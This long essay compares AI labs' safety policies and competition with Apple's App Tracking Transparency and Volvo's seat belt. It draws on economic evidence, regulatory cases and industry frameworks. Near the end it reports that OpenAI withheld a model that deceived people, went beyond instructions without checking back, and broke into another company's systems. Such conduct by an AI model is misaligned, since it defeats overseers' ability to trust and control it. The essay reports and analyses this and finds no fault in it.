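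ATT very probably hurt small advertisers, though perhaps by much less than 39%. The standard errors imply a range of about 13% to 54%. The median retailer had also been getting only about 1% of its revenue from people who arrived directly from Facebook or Instagram. That measure leaves out people who saw an advertisement and came back later by another route, but there would have to be a great many of them for weaker advertising to cut a shop's revenue by two fifths. ATT also arrived in the spring of 2021, as ordinary shops were reopening after pandemic lockdowns, and small online retailers that had found their customers through Meta may have lost the most business as a result. Aridor and colleagues found that the two groups' revenues had moved together before ATT, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

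In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that ATT would reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion, or more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. A 2021 Financial Times estimate, also of about $10 billion, covered several companies together. Wehner had some incentive to blame Apple, because Meta was also losing young users to TikTok. Meta recovered within two years, partly by using its remaining data and AI to predict what people would buy. Its revenue reached a record of nearly $135 billion in 2023, though it might have been even higher without ATT.

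Apple's own gain is harder to establish. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported figures from Branch, a company that measures mobile advertising. They attributed 58% of the iPhone app downloads that came from advertisements to Apple's App Store ads, up from 17% a year earlier. But ATT also changed what Branch could see. Suppose that Branch could still see every download from Apple's advertisements, but only 15% of those from other companies' advertisements because everyone else had refused tracking. Apple's measured share would then have been

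17 / (17 + 0.15 × 83) = 58%,

even if its real share had stayed at 17%. The assumption is extreme, and Apple probably did gain some business, because its advertisements kept working while its rivals' got worse. But the Branch figures can't show how much. Among the advertisers Aridor and colleagues studied, those who had depended most on Meta moved about five percentage points of their spending to Google.

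### What iPhone users gained

Kollnig and colleagues took 1,759 British iPhone apps in versions from before and after ATT, ran each one for 30 seconds, and recorded what it sent over the internet. Before ATT, 26% of the apps sent out the advertising identifier. Afterwards, on a phone set to refuse tracking, none did. This improved privacy, especially against data brokers, which gather information about people from many sources and sell it. A later study by the economists Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and Huan Tang linked ATT to fewer complaints of financial fraud in American neighbourhoods where more people had iPhones.

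Other tracking continued. The average app contained about as many pieces of tracking software as before, and contacted 4.7 tracking services at startup, up from 4.0. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by obtaining a shared identifier for the phone from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Kollnig and colleagues reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February, some of the apps were still doing it and had added encryption that hid the details.

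Apple kept access to information that it denied to others. Its App Store collected each phone's serial number and a code tied to the owner's Apple account. When Kollnig and colleagues asked Apple whether it might use SKAdNetwork data for advertising, Apple did not deny it but said it aimed advertisements only at groups of at least 5,000 people. Kollnig and colleagues concluded that Apple had "traded more privacy for more concentration of data collection with fewer tech companies".

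### The European cases

On March 31, 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over ATT, for conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. That is about three hours' revenue at Apple's current rate of sales. The authority accepted the aim of asking people for permission but objected to the way Apple did it. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so publishers had to show a second request of their own. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice to allow it. Until late 2021, Apple did not ask permission before using data from its own apps for advertising. The authority thought that small publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own.

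Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. It too objected to the double request, and said Apple could have given users the same protection with a single one. Apple said it would appeal. In Germany, the Federal Cartel Office told Apple in February 2025 that, in its preliminary view, Apple was holding other companies to stricter rules than itself. The office criticized Apple's definition of tracking, and said Apple's request for its own advertising encouraged users to agree while the prompt for other companies' apps encouraged them to refuse. That December the office was asking publishers and advertisers for their views on changes Apple had offered, which included more neutral and similar wording for both requests.

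Apple argued that ATT gives people a clear choice, that it applies to every developer including Apple, and that Apple asks separately before personalizing its own advertisements. It also blamed lobbying by companies that profit from tracking, and warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. Apple had a point about the lobbying, since the advertising industry had brought the French complaint and, as Kollnig and colleagues note, had spent years failing to get the consent that European law already required.

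Still, the authorities sensibly asked whether a rule that was easier on rivals than ATT could have protected people just as well, and whether Apple followed its own rule. If Apple had shown its own users the same blunt prompt from the start, it would have given them at least as much privacy and its rivals less to complain about. The same two questions are useful for judging the rules that AI labs propose or impose.

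### Claude Fable 5 and other AI developers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a public version of Mythos, the model the company had earlier withheld, with extra safeguards. If a user asked for help with a cyberattack or dangerous biology, a notice appeared and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. On page 13 of a 319-page safety document, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would still answer people who were building advanced language models, but that the company would quietly make those answers worse. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

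Many AI researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within about two days Anthropic apologized but kept the restriction, saying that Opus 4.8 would take over these requests too, with a notice.

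*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so Anthropic would have needed longer to make one robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and would let the company release the model sooner. That may be true, but it means Anthropic was prepared to deceive some paying customers to save time.

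Disclosure also greatly reduces the harm to a rival. Someone who sees the notice can take the question to another company's model, whereas someone given a secretly weakened answer might spend weeks on a bad design without knowing to look elsewhere. With the hand-off, the loss is roughly the gap in performance between Fable and the best available substitute. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives scores of 80% for Fable, 69% for Opus 4.8 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer who lost access to Fable for this work could still use Opus 4.8, which scored higher than GPT-5.5.

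OpenAI and Google also have their own strong models and presumably don't rely on Claude to design their next ones. The restriction probably matters more to university researchers and small developers, just as ATT seems to have hurt small shops more than large ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about rivals in China.

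Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction, saying it was concerned about the overall pace of AI development and about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In a later heading in the same document, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". The heading is weak evidence of a motive, but it describes the effect of the limits rather well.

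Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research. If the pace of development is the danger, Anthropic's own work adds to it, probably more than the work of the people it restricted. The restriction therefore has the same defect as Apple's definition of tracking. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than other developers', but METR's reviewers were not convinced that those safeguards would be enough for more capable models.

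Mowshowitz is more relaxed about the restriction in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks it may be motivated by both competition and safety, and that either is a legitimate reason not to help others build a rival product. That seems right. OpenAI also forbids customers from using its models to develop competing ones, and few people expect a carmaker to lend its engineers to a competitor. But a company that refuses for commercial reasons shouldn't expect credit for making AI safer.

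### Ben Thompson's argument from coincidence

The Fable episode prompted Thompson to compare Anthropic with Apple. He argues in Stratechery that Anthropic's business needs keep leading to policies that the company explains as safety measures.

Cheap open models soon imitate the leading ones, so a lab that only supplies a model to other companies' software may never recover its costs. Thompson thinks labs will therefore try to replace that software and deal with its users directly. He expects Anthropic to restrict other companies' access to its models as it does this, and to cite safety as the reason.

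When Anthropic launched Fable, it said it would keep all customers' data for 30 days, including data it had promised some businesses it would not keep. It said it needed the data to catch people getting around its safeguards and would not train models on it. Thompson notes that records of real work are extremely valuable for training, and that Anthropic had put nothing in place, such as storage with a third party, to stop it from changing its mind. He can imagine the company one day deciding that safety requires it to train on the data.

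Thompson thinks Anthropic's safety arguments persuade people because the company believes them, and he calls the match between its mission and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". That sincerity is part of what worries him, because people who are sure their intentions are good can justify almost anything. A customer can do without an iPhone, but perhaps nobody could avoid the effects of an AI more powerful than governments.

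The pattern Thompson describes can arise without bad faith. Suppose Anthropic's staff sincerely propose ten safety measures, five that would help the business and five that would hurt it. The first five will meet little resistance, while the others will face hard questions about cost, and perhaps two of them will be adopted. An outsider would then see seven safety measures, five of them profitable. The outsider would be wrong to conclude that the measures were a pretext, or to assume that the company would adopt the next expensive one.

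Thompson's examples are less one-sided than he suggests, however. Anthropic seems to have lost some business over the data policy, since Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons its growth slowed that summer. Thompson also infers too much from the limits on Fable. They show that Anthropic doesn't want to help others build leading models, just as most companies don't want to help their competitors, but they don't show that it thinks no one else should build such models at all.

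### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Sacks's complaint was closer to Salop and Scheffman's idea of raising rivals' costs, with government doing so on Anthropic's behalf.

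Start-ups are vulnerable to regulation because many of the costs of complying are the same for a company of any size. If a law required every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing and paperwork, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at its current pace, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would pay half.

California's SB 53, the law that Anthropic most prominently supported, can't have given it much of an advantage over anyone. Anthropic endorsed the law in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. As Dario Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its heavier requirements. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so it had to change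 little to comply, but OpenAI and Google published similar documents.

Lansing makes a better case for suspicion. She notes that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. But Anthropic had also asked for amendments to SB 1047, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Still, a self-interested company would be expected to welcome rules it already meets and resist more demanding ones, as Anthropic did.

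Lansing cites a Politico report that by October 2026 Anthropic's representatives were quietly pitching something more demanding, a bill in Congress that would let the government block the release of a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. For ATT, Apple wrote a definition that left out its own use of data. A power to block the most dangerous models, however, would probably fall first on whichever lab had the most capable one, which in 2026 was often Anthropic. Competitors could catch up while the government held back Anthropic's model.

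That makes the bill an odd way to raise rivals' costs, but it could still have that effect. The government might use the power so rarely that it barely affected Anthropic, while the company kept the credit for proposing it. Or Anthropic might expect its safeguards to satisfy officials sooner than its competitors' would. A leading lab might also gain from an industry-wide slowdown if buyers kept using the best model already on sale. Outsiders would need to see the bill's text, especially its tests and exemptions, to judge which labs it would burden most.

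### What Anthropic tells investors about regulation

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic says it has advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", which is the opposite of what Sacks alleged. Anthropic also supports industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, and acknowledges that they "would apply to us". These standards would cover much the same activity as the limits on Fable, but without exempting Anthropic. If they were adopted, Anthropic would have a good answer to Howard's objection.

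Lansing points to another passage, in which Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than its less open competitors. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to publish more, because a lab that reveals a flaw may raise its own costs without raising its rivals'.

Anthropic also warns that its views could make it a political target. *Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences Anthropic fears, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic says it expects to continue its political activity regardless.

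These statements deserve only moderate weight, as do the filing's other risk warnings, which fill about 94 pages according to Nolan. A company can truthfully say that a rule might slow its growth while privately thinking this unlikely. But Anthropic has suffered real political harm. By the time it filed, it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the president had told federal agencies to stop using its products. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally try harder to avoid angering them.

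### Apple's control over its rivals

Apple did not need outside approval to introduce ATT. It announced the rule in June 2020, gave developers some extra months to prepare, and then required them to show the prompt or leave the App Store. Facebook ran full-page newspaper advertisements in December 2020 accusing Apple of harming small businesses, but it complied because its business depended on iPhone users. Regulators took nearly four years to impose the first fine, and the French authority that imposed it did not order Apple to change the prompt.

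AI labs have no such hold over one another. OpenAI doesn't need Anthropic's permission to reach users, so if Anthropic wants to bind OpenAI, it must persuade a legislature. Its opponents can try to persuade the same legislators. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Any law that passes will contain compromises with people who want Anthropic to gain nothing from it. Those compromises offer some protection against self-serving rules, but they may also weaken rules that the public needs.

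Governments can also act against the lab. Soon after Fable's release, the US government learned of a way around the model's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, including those on its own staff. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer. It said it considered the weakness minor, but it had to comply anyway. Anthropic lost its best product, at least for a while, because of an order that officials justified by the same concern about dangerous AI that the company had spent years urging Washington to take seriously.

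Anthropic has power over companies that build on Claude. In June 2025 it sharply reduced access for Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The decision inconvenienced Windsurf's customers, but they had other good models to choose from, as almost everyone does for now. That could change as labs hand more of their research to AI. If one lab's model became so good at AI research that others could not keep up without it, that lab could impose a restriction like the one on Fable without any legislature's approval, and the restriction could burden its rivals as heavily as ATT burdened Meta.

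## How rivals copy safety features and the leader loses its distinction

A company that leads on safety can do nothing wrong and still lose its advantage when rivals catch up. Every new car now has a three-point seat belt, so the belt is no longer a reason to choose a Volvo. Volvo let its rivals use the patent for free, which people often cite as a case of a company putting lives before profit. That account is broadly true, but Volvo probably gave up less than it seems, and many carmakers adopted the belt only when governments made them.

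### Nils Bohlin's belt

Most car belts of the 1950s had a single strap. A lap belt crosses the hips and keeps people in the car, but in a head-on crash the upper body folds over it, and the strap can ride up from the pelvis into the abdomen. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates from American crash records that lap belts cut deaths among back-seat car passengers by 76% in rollovers but not at all in frontal crashes. The main alternative in Sweden was a diagonal belt across the chest, developed by Vattenfall, the state power company. Volvo offered a diagonal belt from 1957, but its accident investigators found that people wearing one could still fly out when a door burst open.

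Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president, had a relative who died in a crash partly because of the diagonal belt's shortcomings. In 1958 he hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab. Bohlin ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips, and joined them in a downward-pointing V at a buckle low beside the hip. This puts the load on the ribcage and pelvis, the strongest parts of the body, as Bohlin explains in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977). He anchored the buckle directly to the car's structure to keep the lap strap from sliding upwards. The wearer could fasten the belt with one hand.

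Kahane estimates that lap belts cut deaths among people in the front seats of cars by 27%. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* cites a US government estimate of at least 45% for three-point belts.

The idea of a three-point seat belt came before Bohlin's design. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether his belt was new enough to patent, because another three-point belt already existed. Autoliv, a seat belt manufacturer, also says the concept came before Volvo's version. Bohlin contributed a geometry that worked well and was easy to use, and Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of its cars in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963.

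### What the free patent cost Volvo

In the popular account, Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt in 1959 because it "had more value as a free life saving tool" than as a source of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced those words to a 2013 article on a British car website. The date is also uncertain, since Volvo says it made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT places the decision around 1963. Nobody seems to dispute that Volvo let other companies use the design without paying.

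Volvo's American patent dated from July 1962 and would have lasted 17 years. From September 1973, US rules required belts of this general kind in the front seats of nearly all new cars, and Americans bought about ten million cars a year. By a rough estimate, a royalty of $1 a car would have earned Volvo at most a little under $60 million before the patent expired.

Volvo would probably have collected much less. Regulators might have hesitated to require a design that one foreign company owned. Rival carmakers could have fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, as American manufacturers did until 1973, or challenged the patent by pointing to the earlier three-point belt. In 1959 Volvo could not have known that any government would require the belt. Its customers were sceptical of it, so an exclusive right to sell it can't have looked very valuable.

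Volvo probably expected a modest cost (*c*), and it had some reason to expect a benefit (*b*). Volvo (2009) recounts that Engellau saw the advantage of giving the company a distinct profile, and that safety was the obvious thing to emphasize. He may well have cared about saving lives too, given his relative's death. The free patent is consistent with that concern but does little to prove it. The patent has certainly been good publicity, since Volvo still mentions it on its website more than sixty years later.

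### How much the law did

Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden without a law requiring people to wear them. By 1961 more than three quarters of new cars there had belts of some kind, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA). Many of these were probably Vattenfall's diagonal belts, not Bohlin's.

In the United States, legislators did more to spread seat belts. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, about half the states had belt laws by 1964, and American manufacturers made lap belts standard at about that time. The first federal rule, which took effect in January 1968, required shoulder belts in the front seats wherever a lap belt alone would let a test dummy hit the top of the windscreen frame. Volkswagen and apparently several other German makers switched to three-point belts that year, long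 before Germany required belts in new cars. American companies instead added a separate shoulder strap, which only 15% to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also used. They combined the two only when another federal rule required it, fourteen years after Volvo had done so.

Volvo's evidence influenced the law, however. In *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, Bohlin (1967) compared 37,511 belted and unbelted front-seat occupants. No belted occupant died in an accident below 60 miles an hour, while unbelted occupants died in every speed range. Bohlin later wrote that, as far as he understood, his report had been decisive in keeping the American requirement for shoulder belts and in Australia's decision to make wearing belts compulsory.

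The comparison probably overstated the belt's benefit somewhat because, as Kahane points out about early research of this kind, people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes. But later research with better methods also found large benefits, so the regulators who relied on Bohlin's figures reached the right decision.

Almost every car in Bohlin's data had belts, yet people wore only 26% of them. He observed in 1977 that the protection a belt gives is roughly

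*u* × *e*,

where *u* is the share of people who wear it and *e* is how much it reduces injuries for those who do. Suppose a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%. At the 11% usage that Kahane gives for the United States around 1980, such belts would prevent about 5% of deaths. At the 86% usage of 2012, they would prevent about 39%. Laws account for much of that increase. In Germany, usage rose from about 60% to over 90% after the government introduced a fine in 1984.

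Carmakers did adopt some features before the law required them. Kahane describes a windscreen with a thicker, more flexible layer of plastic between its sheets of glass. All American-made cars had it from the 1966 model year, two years before a federal standard took effect, and it reduced the rate of serious facial cuts from windscreens by 74%. Drivers didn't have to do anything to benefit from it, and most probably never noticed it. Carmakers were much slower to provide seat belts, which people had to wear to benefit from.

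The American rules raised costs for Volvo's rivals more than for Volvo, because its cars already had the required seat belts, but they also took away a reason to buy a Volvo.

### Volvo after its rivals caught up

Volvo introduced side airbags in 1994 and a seat designed to reduce whiplash in 1998, and other carmakers soon offered both. Suppliers speed up this copying, because a company that develops an airbag with one carmaker wants to sell it to the rest. Volvo also often adopted features after its rivals. Mercedes-Benz was first to sell a car with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The United States required it on all new cars by the 2012 model year. In Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*, David Ward, then head of the international crash-testing body, attributed such progress to both "regulatory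 push" and "demand pull".

By 2025 more than a dozen brands, including Honda, Hyundai, Mazda and Toyota, had at least one model with the top award from the IIHS, the insurers' crash-testing institute. Families can now buy a very safe car from almost any large manufacturer, often for less than a Volvo costs.

Even a company that stays ahead earns less from its lead as all cars improve. Kahane reports that 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks in 1960, over 662 billion miles of driving, and 21,696 died in 2012, over 2,653 billion miles. For a car that covers 12,000 miles a year, the annual risk of a death inside it fell from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 10,000. At the $3 million per life used earlier, a car 20% safer than average was worth about $300 a year extra to a buyer in 1960, but only about $60 in 2012.

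Volvo sold a record 763,000 cars in 2024 and about 710,000 in 2025. The fall probably had little to do with safety, since the company faced American tariffs and fierce competition in China. BMW, which has never made safety its main selling point, sells about three times as many cars. Volvo's reputation has helped it survive as a small premium brand, which may be the most a safety brand can do once its rivals' cars are safe too.

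Volvo is still looking for new distinctions. The company's *Safety is in our DNA* promotes a "multi-adaptive" seat belt, which its engineers developed in 2025 for the electric EX60. The belt adjusts how firmly it holds people according to their size and the type of crash. This may be a real improvement, but it is harder to explain to a customer than the difference between a car with seat belts and a car without them. Volvo also promoted lidar, a laser sensor, as a major safety advance in its EX90, then dropped it from later cars after a dispute with the supplier.

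Since 2020 Volvo has limited its new cars to 112 miles an hour, and few rivals have copied it. Few Volvo buyers want to drive faster than that, so the limit loses Volvo few sales, whereas it would make a Porsche much less appealing. Like Apple's privacy promise, the limit is a strategy credit, which rivals don't copy because they would have to give up more than the leader did. But a feature that rivals don't think is worth copying may not sell many cars for Volvo either.

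### Safety frameworks at other AI labs

If AI labs resemble carmakers, a lab that leads on safety will raise the standard for everyone and then lose its advantage, unless it keeps finding improvements that customers notice. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Under it, Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a set threshold, Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

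OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By early 2025 about a dozen companies had similar frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic (2025) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as both an internal guide and "a model for industry-wide safety standards". The company hopes for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer and so raise one another's standards.

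Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, doubts that the similar documents prove copying and suggests that the labs may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. The dates give him considerable support. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul.

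Government pressure explains why so many companies published a framework, and when. It explains less well why the frameworks are similar, since the labs could have met the governments' request in other ways. Many share a basic design in which safeguards depend on whether a model reaches set thresholds of dangerous ability. Anthropic's example probably influenced this, but so did METR, an evaluation group that was already developing the idea under an earlier name when Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic is therefore rather like Volvo, in that it was the first big company to put someone else's idea into practice, and governments then did much to spread it.

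Customers played little part in the spread of these frameworks. Daniela Amodei's idea that customer demand pushes rivals to offer safeguards may hold for protection against leaks and manipulation. But a bank has no use for a biological weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy or a rival's, so the frameworks' spread is poor evidence that the market rewards this kind of safety.

Dubach also argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. The opposite seems more likely for features that customers want, because companies usually copy whoever is taking their business. His argument is more convincing for precautions that customers dislike, because a rival can win business by leaving them out.

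Whether the leader benefits from being copied also depends on the kind of precaution. Volvo lost an advantage when rivals copied the three-point belt. Anthropic's screening classifiers, however, make Claude more expensive to run and more likely to refuse ordinary requests. If OpenAI and Google used equally expensive classifiers, Anthropic would no longer be at a disadvantage. So a lab can sincerely want its rivals to copy its safeguards and also profit when they do.

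### OpenAI's caution in September 2026

By September 2026 it was no longer obvious which lab was leading on safety. On September 1, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the most powerful of these abilities. Anthropic had handled Mythos in a similar way that spring. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Anthropic's promotion of new versions of Fable and Mythos as less likely to interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic said that its safeguards would trigger 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often on cybersecurity for some users.

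These figures don't show that Anthropic had become less safe. If the old safeguards stopped 100 biology questions and only five were dangerous, the new ones could stop 15 and still catch all five, or they could miss some. Customers would notice the 85 fewer interruptions either way, but they couldn't tell whether the dangerous questions were still being stopped.

Copying also went in the other direction. Anthropic introduced a way to monitor how businesses use its models without storing their data, which Axios describes as very similar to one OpenAI had recently previewed. Anthropic's earlier requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days had been unpopular, so the company had a commercial reason to catch up.

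On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

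Withholding the model cost OpenAI more than publishing a framework, because the model was nearly ready to sell. But it is still weak evidence of how far OpenAI would go to prevent a catastrophe. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for a business that wants to leave it unsupervised, so OpenAI might have withheld it for commercial reasons alone. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month.

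OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios expected both labs to alternate between optimism and caution as they tried to satisfy investors and regulators at once.

This doesn't show that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, since both labs were building models with similar abilities and finding similar problems, and might have responded alike without watching each other. But a customer who had thought of Anthropic as the lab that holds back dangerous models could now say the same of OpenAI. In that respect the prediction from Volvo seems right. It may be less accurate about the value of a safety lead. Volvo's lead became less valuable because cars became safer, but businesses are giving AI models more access and less supervision, so each year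 they may have more to lose from a failure.

### Copied belts and copied policies

A well-designed belt works much the same in a Toyota as in a Volvo, regardless of what Toyota's executives think about safety, but a badly designed copy can protect people less well. Bohlin thought most three-point belts sold in the 1960s had unacceptable faults. On some, the buckle sat over the abdomen at the end of a short strap, where it could cause the injuries his design avoided. When a Dutch research institute reported in 1976 that lap belts and three-point belts differed little in effectiveness, Bohlin objected that the three-point group probably included many of these poor designs.

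Safety policies are even easier to copy badly. Two labs can publish almost identical thresholds but put very different effort into testing their models. Each lab usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A lab eager to release a model can interpret the same wording more loosely than a cautious one, and outsiders may never find out.

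A lab can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, whereas Volvo could not remove the seat belts from cars it had already sold. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include publicly disclosing that it has done so. Even with such conditions, labs that watch one another can copy a rival's looser rules as easily as its precautions.

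Laws could standardize AI labs' safety policies, as they have seat belts. American rules specify how strong a belt must be and where its anchors go, and require it to stay intact in a 30-mile-an-hour crash test. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but leaves most of the content to them. They may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. In California, a lab can still distinguish itself with a stricter policy, but no longer just by having one.

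The classifiers that screen what people ask a model are closer to seat belts than the policies are, because they are technology that specialists can test by attacking it. Rival labs can also build their own versions from published research, such as Anthropic's 2025 paper. Bohlin's formula still applies, with *u* as the share of use that the classifiers screen, because a classifier protects people only when it is running, just as a belt does only when it is fastened. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

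## Whom the safety protects: the buyer or everyone else

Volvo's seat belts protect the car's buyer and passengers, and an iPhone's privacy settings protect its owner, so both companies could charge customers for their own protection. The classifiers that lapsed for eleven months at Anthropic protect people who may never have heard of Claude. A lab that prevents a catastrophe mostly benefits people who pay it nothing, so the analogy may fail here even if everyone involved is sincere and every safety claim is true.

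### What buyers will pay to protect strangers

External harm is damage from a product to people who neither bought nor sold it. Factory smoke is the usual example. People downwind breathe it whether or not they buy what the factory makes, and customers who live elsewhere have no selfish reason to pay for a filter.

Let *H* be the expected harm that a precaution avoids, which is the reduction in the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do. If a share *s* of that harm would have fallen on the customers, the most they will pay out of self-interest is

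*s* × *H*.

For a seat belt, *s* is close to 1. For a precaution against an engineered pandemic, *s* is roughly the customers' share of the people who might fall ill.

Suppose a precaution costs a lab $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It avoids $1 billion of expected harm a year, five times its cost. If customers would bear 1% of the harm, they will pay at most $10 million a year for the precaution. Unless the lab expects to benefit in some other way, its leaders would have to value the added safety at more than $190 million a year to adopt it.

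Even $10 million is optimistic. Shared among 10,000 customers, the protection is worth $1,000 to each, but a customer who switches to a cheaper rival still gets it as long as the lab keeps taking the precaution. A Volvo's seat belts, by contrast, protect only the people riding in it. Some customers would pay extra to protect strangers, as some people do for fair-trade coffee, but most of the shoppers who started with the $12 gift card would not give up $2 even for their own privacy.

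### Heavier cars

Protecting buyers can also endanger other people. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more sharply, so extra weight protects the people in the heavier vehicle but increases the danger to those in the lighter one.

*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) measured how a vehicle's weight affects deaths in the other vehicle in a crash, using police reports from eight American states that covered 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes. The chance that someone in a given vehicle died was about one in 500, and an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised that chance by 47%. The evidence suggests that the weight itself was to blame, rather than drivers of heavy vehicles having worse crashes because they speed, for example. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, deaths were no more likely if both were heavy.

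After controlling for drivers' ages and other characteristics, Anderson and Auffhammer found that an extra 1,000 pounds lowered the risk in the heavier vehicle by about a tenth of a percentage point and raised it in the other vehicle by about the same amount. On these figures, a family that buys a heavier car mostly transfers the danger to someone else. Its neighbours then have a reason to buy heavier cars too, and if they do, everyone pays for more steel and fuel with little change in deaths. In the published version, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) put the cost to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon.

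White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash that people in sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickups avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people, including pedestrians and cyclists. The exact ratio is uncertain. White (2002) had put it at 2.5 in a working paper on crashes from 1995 to 1999, and Anderson and Auffhammer caution that people who choose such vehicles may also drive more aggressively. But both of White's estimates imply that these vehicles caused more deaths than they prevented.

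Newer figures show that the effect of extra weight depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) reports that, for every million cars of below-average weight, an extra 500 pounds saved 17 of their drivers a year and killed at most one driver in the cars they hit. For pickups already above the average of 4,000 pounds, the same 500 pounds saved one driver and killed seven in the cars they hit. The Volvo XC90 weighs more than 4,000 pounds, and IIHS's earlier figures, which showed no driver deaths in the XC90, did not count deaths in the cars it hit.

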